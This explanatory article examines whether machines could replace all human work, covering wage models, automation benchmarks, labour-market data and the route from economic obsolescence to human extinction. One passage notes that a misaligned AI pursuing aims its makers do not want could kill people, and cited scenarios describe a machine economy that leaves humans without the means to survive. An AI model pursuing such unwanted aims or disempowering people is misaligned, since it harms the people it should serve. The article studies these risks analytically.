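# Complete Substitution of Humans by Machines, and Whether Technological Progress Could End in Human Extinction

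## What is complete substitution, and why might it end in extinction?

Complete substitution is a hypothetical condition in which machines can do all human work, including any new kinds that appear later, at lower cost than people. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers study it because most people live on wages, and wages depend on somebody needing the work. Some of these writers think that humanity could eventually die out if it had no economic use. Others expect people to live well on what the machines produce, and still others doubt that machines will ever do everything.

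### Ordinary automation and complete substitution

Ordinary automation takes over particular tasks and leaves people the work around them. The calculator took over arithmetic, but somebody still had to understand the problem, choose which numbers to multiply and notice when the answer made no sense. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the calculator to show how AI could differ, since AI systems increasingly do the calculation and also judge when and how to apply it. A clerk whose arithmetic was automated could move to work that required judgment. Under complete substitution, machines do that work too, along with any other job the clerk might train for.

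The part about the next job matters because people usually answer fears of automation by saying that new jobs replace old ones. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, therefore defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a technology that can substitute for human workers in every task, including physical work and future tasks.

Complete substitution requires machines that can do all economically valuable human work more cheaply than people can. AGI means only that technology can do all of this work at some price, which is also how Restrepo (2025) uses the term in *We Won't be Missed*. If a machine needed the whole output of a power station to replace one plumber, the plumber would still be cheaper to hire.

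Survey researchers use a similar concept, high-level machine intelligence. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) defined it for the AI researchers they polled as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore aspects of work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. A society could therefore reach this point and still employ people because of law, habit or taste.

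The concept is still hard to define. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey series, ran its latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, respondents gave even odds that machines could do all tasks by 2042, but the date for all occupations was 2098. An occupation seems to be little more than a set of tasks, and the researchers do not know why the two dates are 56 years apart. Any single date for complete substitution probably depends as much on the wording of the question as on what the respondents know.

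### Substitutes, complements and pay

A machine is a substitute for workers if it replaces them, and a complement if it makes their work more valuable. The calculator was both, because it replaced clerks who did sums for a living and complemented engineers who needed the sums done. *The Turing Trap* (2022) argues that as machines become better substitutes, workers lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology.

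Pay depends on marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of an input. If hiring a tenth baker would earn a bakery another $200 a day after paying for flour, that baker's marginal product is $200 a day. The owner gains by hiring at any wage below $200 and loses at any wage above it, and competition between bakeries pushes the wage towards it. A better oven that lets the tenth baker add $300 is a complement, and it raises pay. A robot that does everything the baker does for $50 a day is a substitute. No owner will then pay a baker more than $50, however skilled the baker is or however high the baker's rent.

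*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts the extreme case in one line of algebra:

Y = A · F(K, L + M)

Here Y is output, A the level of technology, K capital such as buildings and tools, L human labour, and M machines in the form of AI computing and robots. Because the equation adds L and M, a unit of machines is as good as a unit of labour, and a million new robots affect production exactly as a million new workers would.

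Economists also track the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States it has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. The share and the wage can move in opposite directions. If an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while the same workers' total pay rises from 60 to 90, their pay has risen by half but their share has fallen from 60 per cent to 9. The remaining 910 goes to the owners of everything else, which may affect who gets to make decisions.

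### Obsolescence, disempowerment and extinction

People who write about this subject often run together three outcomes that can occur separately.

Obsolescence is a person's or group's loss of economic usefulness. Danaher, in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, defines it more broadly as no longer being useful or used, and stresses that it is always relative to some standard. His example is the "human computers", people who once did arithmetic for scientific and military research. They became obsolete because digital computers raised the standard beyond what they could match, even though they were as good at arithmetic as before. Obsolescence in this sense "is not a state of nonexistence or death", as *Automation and Utopia* puts it.

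Danaher doubts that people could become obsolete at everything, because they keep finding new purposes and value some activities for their own sake. Human chess tournaments, for example, remain popular even though machines have long outplayed humans. Danaher seems right about purposes in general, but most people who play chess do not earn a living from it, so the argument offers little reassurance about income.

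Disempowerment is the loss of influence over resources and decisions. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off or even grow richer while their influence over the economy shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs although the economy looks rich. Retired people show that obsolescence need not lead to either kind. Most of them do no paid work, yet they vote, own houses and draw pensions. It is much less clear whether this would still hold if nobody worked, because today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves.

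Extinction is the death of all biological humans, even if artificial minds continue civilisation. An asteroid could cause it even at full employment, and people could lose all influence but go on living for a very long time.

Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, applied the idea to outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent loss of control can qualify even if everybody is still alive. Taken literally, this wording might not cover human extinction followed by a thriving machine civilisation, because intelligent life from Earth would continue. It is simpler to count human extinction as an existential catastrophe whether or not machines succeed us, and to ask separately whether successors would make up for the loss.

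The best-known statistic in this area comes from the AI Impacts survey, in which researchers estimated the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Portfolio reports that the mean answer in the latest round was 18.3 per cent and the median 10 per cent. Because the question combined the two outcomes, the answers don't show how likely researchers think extinction alone is.

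### The argument in six claims

Samothrakis (2018), in *Viewpoint*, summarises a blunt version of the argument. In this version, machines can do a person's work, so part of humanity becomes superfluous and gradually dies off because it can no longer sell its labour and buy what it needs. Samothrakis rejects this for the foreseeable future and expects machines to lengthen working hours instead. He grants that there would be a case for the argument once machines are as versatile as humans and cost less to reproduce.

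The blunt version leaves out a lot. For example, workers who are no longer needed may still have savings, votes, land or generous relatives. The full argument needs six claims.

1. Machines can do all human work. No task could remain, physical, social or not yet invented, that only a person can do. *AI and the Economy* (2026) disagrees and expects people to concentrate on judgement, leadership and dealings with one another, while *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) holds that people will still have to set the machines' aims, check their work and carry the liability.

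2. Machines come to do it more cheaply. The full cost of machine work, with hardware, energy and computing time included, would have to fall below the cost of a person in every line of work. Restrepo's reply is that computing capacity is finite at any moment and may be worth more elsewhere, so that some tasks could stay with people even though machines are able to do them.

3. People lose their earnings. Since a worker can answer a cheap machine by accepting less, wages would have to fall below the subsistence wage, the lowest on which a person can stay alive. Restrepo denies that this follows: in his model the labour share goes to zero, but average wages end up higher than before AGI.

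4. People lose their influence. Votes, property and protest would have to lose their force once firms and governments can do without people's labour, taxes and military service, a process that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. An opponent would answer that rights do not depend on usefulness, and that the law already protects the votes and savings of people who do no paid work.

5. The resources or births that sustain humanity fail. Food, land, energy or a habitable environment would have to slip out of people's reach, or births would have to stay below deaths for generations, with nobody able or willing to reverse it. The obvious reply comes from *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, which proposes giving displaced workers a small sliver of the rapidly rising output.

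6. Humanity dies out. The failure would have to reach every population, including those who own the machines and those who farm for themselves, and continue until nobody was left. Someone who accepts everything up to this point can still expect survivors, perhaps in the position of pets, a fate that Samothrakis also finds in the literature.

People would need only a small share of resources to survive, but somebody must have both the power and the wish to give it to them, so losing influence could also mean losing those resources. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a machine economy in which most people have no means to bid for the survival of their own species. Its resource use and waste would endanger people by default, unless the leading companies coordinated to provide or allow something like social assistance and environmental protection,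 regardless of what people produce. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sketches one path to such an economy, in which robots with legal personhood overtake people in almost all remaining work, become the main producers and consumers, and leave people a minority of the electorate. The scenario is a story rather than a forecast, but it shows that redistribution is a good answer to the fifth claim only if one also rejects the fourth.

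Researchers also disagree about how complete the substitution has to be. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that, in one standard type of economic model, a single essential physical task that machines can't do is enough to keep the labour share above zero permanently. On that view, the argument depends entirely on the word "all" in the first claim. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires much less substitution. They argue that people could lose influence through steady, incremental improvements in AI, and might still hold some jobs while it happened. One safe occupation would then protect the people in it, but perhaps not many others.

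A chain of six claims is also less likely to be true than it seems. Someone who gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole chain about a 26 per cent chance. But humanity would not be safe just because one claim failed to hold. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its makers and users do not want, could kill people who were still fully employed.

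### The rival reading

So far technology has, on the whole, made people richer, healthier and more capable, and many economists see no reason for this to stop. Barnett, who nonetheless fears for wages, notes that over two centuries of automation average wages rose, living standards improved, and high unemployment never became the lasting problem many had expected. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* puts average returns to labour in the industrial age at about twenty times subsistence needs. Both the hopeful and the fearful views of machines are old. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) recounts that the Victorian writer Samuel Butler imagined machines extending human powers in one work and people degenerating in the care of machines in another.

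The underlying disagreement is about why people gained from technological progress. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* attributes the gains to the scarcity of labor. As factories and tools multiplied, workers became the bottleneck, and employers had to pay them more. If this is the whole explanation, two centuries of rising wages are good evidence about the effects of machines that complement people, but not of machines that replace them.

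But people have also gained as consumers and patients, from cheaper goods and better medicine, and such gains could continue after machines have taken every job. People would still need an income to benefit, however cheap goods became, and after complete substitution that income would have to come from ownership, the state or charity.

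## Can machines do everything people do?

The first claim in the argument is that machines can do all human work. This seems possible in principle, because brains and hands are physical things that already do this work, and no known law of nature prevents other physical things from doing it too. But this reasoning doesn't establish when such machines could be built or what they would cost, and they may still be centuries away. Most of the disagreement is about particular kinds of work and how much progress existing systems have made on them.

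### Why earlier boundaries failed

Economists used to think they knew roughly which tasks machines could take over. In an influential 2003 account, David Autor and colleagues argued that machines could do routine tasks, because workers can spell out the rules and programmers can write them down. Non-routine tasks seemed safe from automation because they depend on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. Medical diagnosis seemed to be such a task. A doctor can explain part of a diagnosis from the textbook, but the rest depends on experience and instinct, which nobody knew how to program.

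Engineers then built systems that diagnose some conditions as accurately as doctors without following any doctor's rules. Such a system looks for patterns by comparing a photograph of the ailment with many thousands of earlier cases. The earlier mistake was to assume that a machine must do a task the way a person does. A second supposed limit on machines, work that needs social skill, has proved similarly unreliable. Shops replaced friendly cashiers with self-service tills, which have no social skill, because many customers only wanted to pay.

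The economist Daniel Susskind concludes that drawing fixed lines between what machines can and cannot do is a mistake. He expects "task encroachment", in which machines gradually and unpredictably take on more of the tasks people do until, in the limit, they do every economically useful task more productively than people. The failure of two boundaries is a good reason to distrust the next one that someone confidently proposes. It is weaker evidence that no boundary exists, since encroachment could slow down and people could keep doing some tasks for a very long time.

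*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about how encroachment proceeds. The researchers took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI performance from experienced workers. They tested whether AI abilities jump suddenly in narrow groups of tasks or improve steadily across many at once, and found mostly steady, broad improvement. This fits Susskind's account, but the study included only tasks that a language model could attempt, so it provides no evidence about physical work such as bricklaying.

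### Work that people may want from people

Susskind does not expect paid human work to vanish even if machines can do everything better, partly because customers sometimes care who does the work. Chess is an example. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a machine play as a team, believing the team would beat a machine playing alone. It did for a while, but machines have improved so much that it is no longer clear the person adds anything. The audience for games between humans has nevertheless grown, contrary to Kasparov's worry that nobody would watch them.

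Care work may be a stronger case than chess, because far more people need it. Susskind distinguishes between understanding another person's emotions and feeling them. Machines already do well at understanding emotions, and on some tests they read faces better than people do. But if a dying patient wants the company of someone who shares their distress, a machine without feelings can't provide that, however well it talks.

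But few people would insist on a human however much better the machine was. Someone who prefers a human doctor today might change their mind if a machine missed half as many cancers. Tastes could also shift towards machines as people grow up with them and come to admire what they make. Restrepo goes further and treats even the human touch as something machines could supply with enough compute. It also matters how many people could work in jobs that depend on a preference for humans.

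Moral and legal responsibility is another reason to keep people in some roles. Many people think a human should pass a prison sentence or decide whether to fire a weapon, even if a machine would decide better. Some hold that only a person can answer for a decision. Others think a defendant is owed judgment by a fellow human, who could in principle be in the defendant's position.

Whether the case for human judges weakens as machines improve depends on the reason behind it. If we want human judges because they can explain their decisions, a machine might eventually explain its own more clearly, and that reason would then favour the machine. If we think the judge must be human whatever the results, better machines can't prove us wrong, but we have to accept worse sentencing decisions. A rule requiring human judges also limits only what machines are allowed to do, regardless of their abilities,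 and a legislature can repeal it. It might not preserve much work either, since one responsible person could sign off thousands of machine decisions in a day.

Exceptions of these kinds could matter a great deal for wages and power, but they don't show that the technology has a limit.

### Physical work and robots

If machines could not do skilled physical work, that would be a technical limit on replacing people. A plumber, for example, works in a different cramped space every day, with old pipes that no drawing shows. Part of the difficulty is cost. Robots that fold laundry exist, but a human cleaner is much cheaper. One essential physical task still done by people might be enough to preserve workers' share of income, so the state of robotics matters more than its limited news coverage suggests.

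Recent evidence comes from Claude Fable 5.2, a model not built mainly for robots, which Anthropic, a leading AI company, launched on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims substantial progress on robotics evaluations, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the details in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Anthropic showed robots under the model's control solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which an AI system steers a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 outperformed other general models on the same setup and most systems built specifically to control robots.

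If general models keep improving at this, physical work may not need a separate breakthrough, but that improvement is far from certain. The company selected and reported these results itself, and RoboDojo uses a simulated robot, whose gears don't wear out and which can't damage anything when it slips. A video of a robot opening a bottle also doesn't show how often the robot fails, how long it takes or what it costs per hour. Skilled physical work still looks like the best candidate for something machines can't do, though more because evidence of success is missing than because of any known obstacle.

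### How long a task can AI complete?

The evidence is much better for work on a computer. The best-known measure is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. This doesn't mean that the model can work reliably for two hours, and it may finish the task in minutes.

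By early 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all of them, the results can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. Longer tasks are expensive to add, because somebody has to pay people to do them first. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, calculates that timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars.

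METR extended the test anyway and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand, from the news site The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

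The new version also included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A likely explanation is how companies train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the result, such as whether a program passes a test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

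This begins to look like the old line between routine and non-routine tasks, with "easy to check" in place of "easy to explain". The new line at least has a known cause, which is the training method. But the old line did not last, so it would be unwise to rely on the new one for long.

### What happens in real research

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their own work AI can do, and this work is messier than a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models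 to users.

These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's test, on which the best models succeed half the time on tasks of roughly 40 hours. On OpenAI's own research, they succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI does in practice, because test designers favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He also argues that the gap between test results and practice is widening. The comparison between METR's and OpenAI's results is rough, since OpenAI estimated the task lengths and pooled whatever agents its researchers were using. Still, Naam seems right that the charts overstate what AI can do now. His case is less reassuring about future progress, given that the success rate on OpenAI's shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

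*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) found a similar split. Agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected the results, so the work still needed someone who knew what a good answer would look like.

Partial automation can still matter a lot. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI. Staff said they used the models mainly as assistants, so for now AI mostly complements these researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration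 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index covers more ordinary work than research at AI companies, which is a small and unusual part of the economy. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers on the platform Upwork had already completed for pay. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026) puts the median project at 11.5 hours of human work.

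An agent receives the client's brief and files, a computer with professional software, and up to 24 hours to work. Human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* lists Fable 5.2 first on the 10 November leaderboard with 41.3 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8 per cent.

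This is one of the fastest rises on any measure of practical work. Some of the July improvement came from better arrangements around the model, such as a second agent that criticised the first one's drafts and sent them back for revision. A buyer can use those arrangements too, so the gain is real, but it may not be repeatable. The Center for AI Safety describes the score as doubling every three months and suggests that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. But the doubling has to end before the score reaches 100 per cent, and the remaining projects may be the hard ones. Agents still do badly when many files must be consistent, as in a 3D model of a house that must be right from every side.

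The index also gives a rough idea of cost. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, and the average project had cost its client about $600. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, a client who tried every project would have spent up to $950 for each acceptable result, which is more than the freelancer charged. At 41.3 per cent, the same budget works out to about $360. These figures leave out the cost of checking which results are acceptable, which could be large. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of people, the judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent from human judges.

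On these projects, models do not fail more often on work that took a person longer, which complicates attempts to date full automation by extending METR's curve. They can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe music that a professional would write down quickly. How long a task takes a person seems to be a fair guide to its difficulty for models in programming, but a poor one in remote work generally.

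Other tests support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes. In GDPval, also from OpenAI, industry experts compare AI and human work on professional tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and the Remote Labor Index in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on them to track real usefulness. They also point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession.

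Epoch AI came closer to testing a whole job when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The business professor Ethan Mollick, who admires Fable 5.2, calls it "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. His definition covers most intellectual tasks on a computer but, as he notes, excludes physical work, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. No system has come close to demonstrating AGI in the stricter sense, which includes all economically valuable work.

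### Are firms replacing people?

Individuals have taken up AI faster than firms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI reached nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis noted in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI, as measured by a US Census Bureau survey question, rose from 18 to 22 per cent over eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

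Freelance markets should show substitution early, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the job. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 per cent in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, job history and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. Clients seem to see less reason to pay for a good record if AI can produce passable work.

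The data behind the 7 per cent fall end in March 2026, before the large jumps in the index, which may explain why the fall seems small beside an automation rate of 41 per cent. Later figures look worse for beginners. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 per cent for the whole market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, describes a shift in demand and finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion, but it could well be true alongside the loss of small jobs.

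The evidence on employees is harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford look for early signs of AI's effects among young workers. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement. Other economists dispute how much of this is due to AI, since software companies, which employ many of these workers, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That count could be too high, because employers may find AI a more flattering explanation than falling sales, or too low, because it misses firms that stop hiring without announcing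 it.

### When might machines do everything?

Forecasters markedly shortened their AI timelines in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance that in 2027 AI will fully automate AI research or even do all digital tasks. He puts the odds of fully automated AI research that year below even, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers it more likely. He also argues that many forecasters were only catching up with what the companies had been reporting for months. If he is right, the sudden shift reflects the forecasters' delay more than a change in AI.

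None of these forecasts covers work such as plumbing. The AI Impacts survey covers all work, and the dates by which it gives a 50% chance of automation are far later, at 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. In the previous round, reported by Grace and colleagues, they were 2047 and 2116. Both dates are now earlier, the second by much more, but they are still 56 years apart.

Part of the reason may be how the survey asked the questions. Different respondents answered each one, and those asked about occupations had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then one they expected to be among the last automated, before giving a date for all occupations. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. The word "occupation" may also bring to mind parts of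 a job that no list of tasks includes, such as noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing.

If that second explanation is right, the later date deserves more weight than its critics give it, because complete substitution requires machines to do those parts too. The respondents answered in December 2024, almost two years before Fable 5.2, so both of their estimates may already be outdated.

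## What happens to wages when machines can do all the work?

Economists who have modelled an economy where machines can do every kind of work mostly expect workers' share of national income to fall towards zero, but they disagree about wages. In one model, wages fall as fast as the price of computers. In Restrepo's model, they settle at or above what people earned before AGI. These results differ because of a few assumptions, especially about whether anything besides labour and computing capacity is scarce.

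### From complement to substitute

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, tries to explain how machines could raise wages for a long time and then lower them. His model has ordinary computers, which complement workers, and intelligent machines, which do the same work as people and so add to the supply of labour. With the symbols slightly changed, the production equation is

Y = A · (H + U)^a · K^b · C^c

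Y is output, A the level of technology, H human labour, U the labour of intelligent machines, K capital such as factories, and C ordinary computers. The exponents show how strongly each input affects output. If a is 0.25, for example, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent.

At first, computers are so expensive that nobody builds intelligent machines, so U is zero. The wage is then a · Y/H, which rises whenever output grows faster than the population. Cheaper computers help workers at this stage because firms buy more of them and output rises.

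Eventually computers become cheap enough for intelligent machines to be worth building. Investors can then choose between intelligent machines and ordinary computers, and they favour whichever earns more until both earn the same return. An intelligent machine therefore earns only what an ordinary computer of the same price would earn, and a person doing the same work can't charge more than the machine. Wages then fall with the price of computers, unless interest rates rise very fast. If that price halves every two years, a worker who starts on $40,000 a year earns $20,000 after two years and $1,250 after ten.

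With parameters that Hanson considers conservative, the economy's annual growth rate rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. People who own a fixed share of the capital get richer while their wages disappear.

Hanson also considers a version in which machines take over jobs one at a time, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Wages then depend on the jobs where people have the largest advantage. If there is a limit to how large that advantage can be, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. Wages could keep rising if there is no limit, or if rich people insist on services from other humans, since demand for those services would grow with the economy.

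The model includes no date, but Hanson mentions his earlier projection that the world economy would start doubling every year or two from around 2025. That hasn't happened. This is stronger evidence against the projection than against the account of wages, which depends only on machines becoming cheap enough to replace people.

### A collapse before automation is complete

Wages might fall before machines can do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much compute (computing capacity, measured in operations per second) a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do tasks that need more compute.

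New jobs don't change this ranking, because Korinek and Suh treat every new job as a new combination of old tasks. Writing instructions for an AI system is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it, all of which people already did. This is a good answer to the claim that new jobs will always protect workers from automation, if the list of basic tasks is in fact fixed.

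In the model, automation raises wages by making the economy more productive and lowers them by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 machines, and each machine can do as much of an automated task as one worker. When machines can do half the tasks, there are two workers on each remaining task and 20 machines on each automated one. Labour is scarce, so employers pay well for it. When machines can do 91 tasks, there are about 11 workers on each remaining task and about 11 machines on each automated one. Workers are no longer scarcer than machines, so a worker earns only what a machine earns, even though nine tasks still need a human.

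Wages can fall suddenly. In Korinek and Suh's simulation with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 per cent.

More machines would make labour scarce again, so the path of wages depends on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
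|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never complete | They keep rising, and output grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

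The starting values in these simulations imply an initial wage of about 1.4 units of output. It then collapses by nearly two-thirds, to 0.5, while output in the baseline AGI scenario goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year. In a further version of the model, where workers have different skills, they don't all lose at the same time. Pay keeps rising for a shrinking group who can still do work that machines can't, while everyone else's pay falls to the machine's rate.

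A government could prevent wages from collapsing by holding back automation. In the baseline scenario, a planner who cares only about wage growth starts doing so in year 14, and wages then keep rising. The lost output is small at first but eventually grows to almost all of what the economy could have produced.

In rich countries, automation may still be at the stage where it raises wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) calculates the labour share, meaning workers' share of income, at which wages would be highest. It estimates that the actual share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so more automation should raise wages there while lowering the labour share. It attributes 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. This is encouraging about the next few years, but much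 less so about the long run. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages rise fastest shortly before they fall, so rapid wage growth would not be evidence that wages will keep rising.

### Longer hours in the meantime

Until machines can replace people "in their totality", Samothrakis expects them to lengthen working hours. This prediction does not cover pay. Workers who compete with machines have little to offer except their time and adaptability, and few could go back to subsistence farming.

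Samothrakis's main evidence is the Industrial Revolution. Peasants had worked roughly 2,000 hours a year, at 11 hours a day for about 180 days. Industrial workers worked closer to 3,500, at 69 hours a week for almost the whole year. But hours then fell from about 1870 to 1980, a period of very rapid mechanisation. Samothrakis attributes much of this fall to labour laws, and points out that no strong labour movement exists today to win more of them. He may be right, but his forecast then depends as much on unions staying weak as on machines becoming intelligent.

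Hanson expects people to work less once wages become negligible, because they would see little point in it. But he assumes that they own a share of the economy's output. Someone with no savings and a falling wage might have to work longer to pay the rent.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo starts from the point at which machines can do everything and asks what a human worker is then worth. For each kind of work, he writes

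X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of work done, L is the amount people do, Q is the compute assigned to the work, and α is the compute needed to match one worker. If matching a bookkeeper takes 10^17 operations per second, then ten bookkeepers plus 10^18 operations per second of compute do the work of twenty bookkeepers. For physical work, Q also includes the energy machines use.

In this model, AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work. Restrepo also assumes that total compute grows without limit and that α eventually stops changing.

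Restrepo then divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy needs more and more bottleneck work as it grows. If the supply of this work stays fixed, either growth stops or the value of an extra hour rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy and food, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. The economy can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work, which he suggests includes crafts, hospitality, judging and perhaps academic economics.

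Firms eventually automate every bottleneck. Suppose that only people maintain the power grid while machines do everything else. As compute grows a thousandfold, the rest of the economy needs far more electricity, but the number of people who can maintain the grid stays the same, so an extra hour of maintenance becomes ever more valuable. A machine could do that work using compute that would otherwise produce something else, and the value of that other output doesn't keep rising. Once the hour of maintenance is worth more, firms automate it. People can still maintain the grid alongside the machines, but the economy no longer depends on them.

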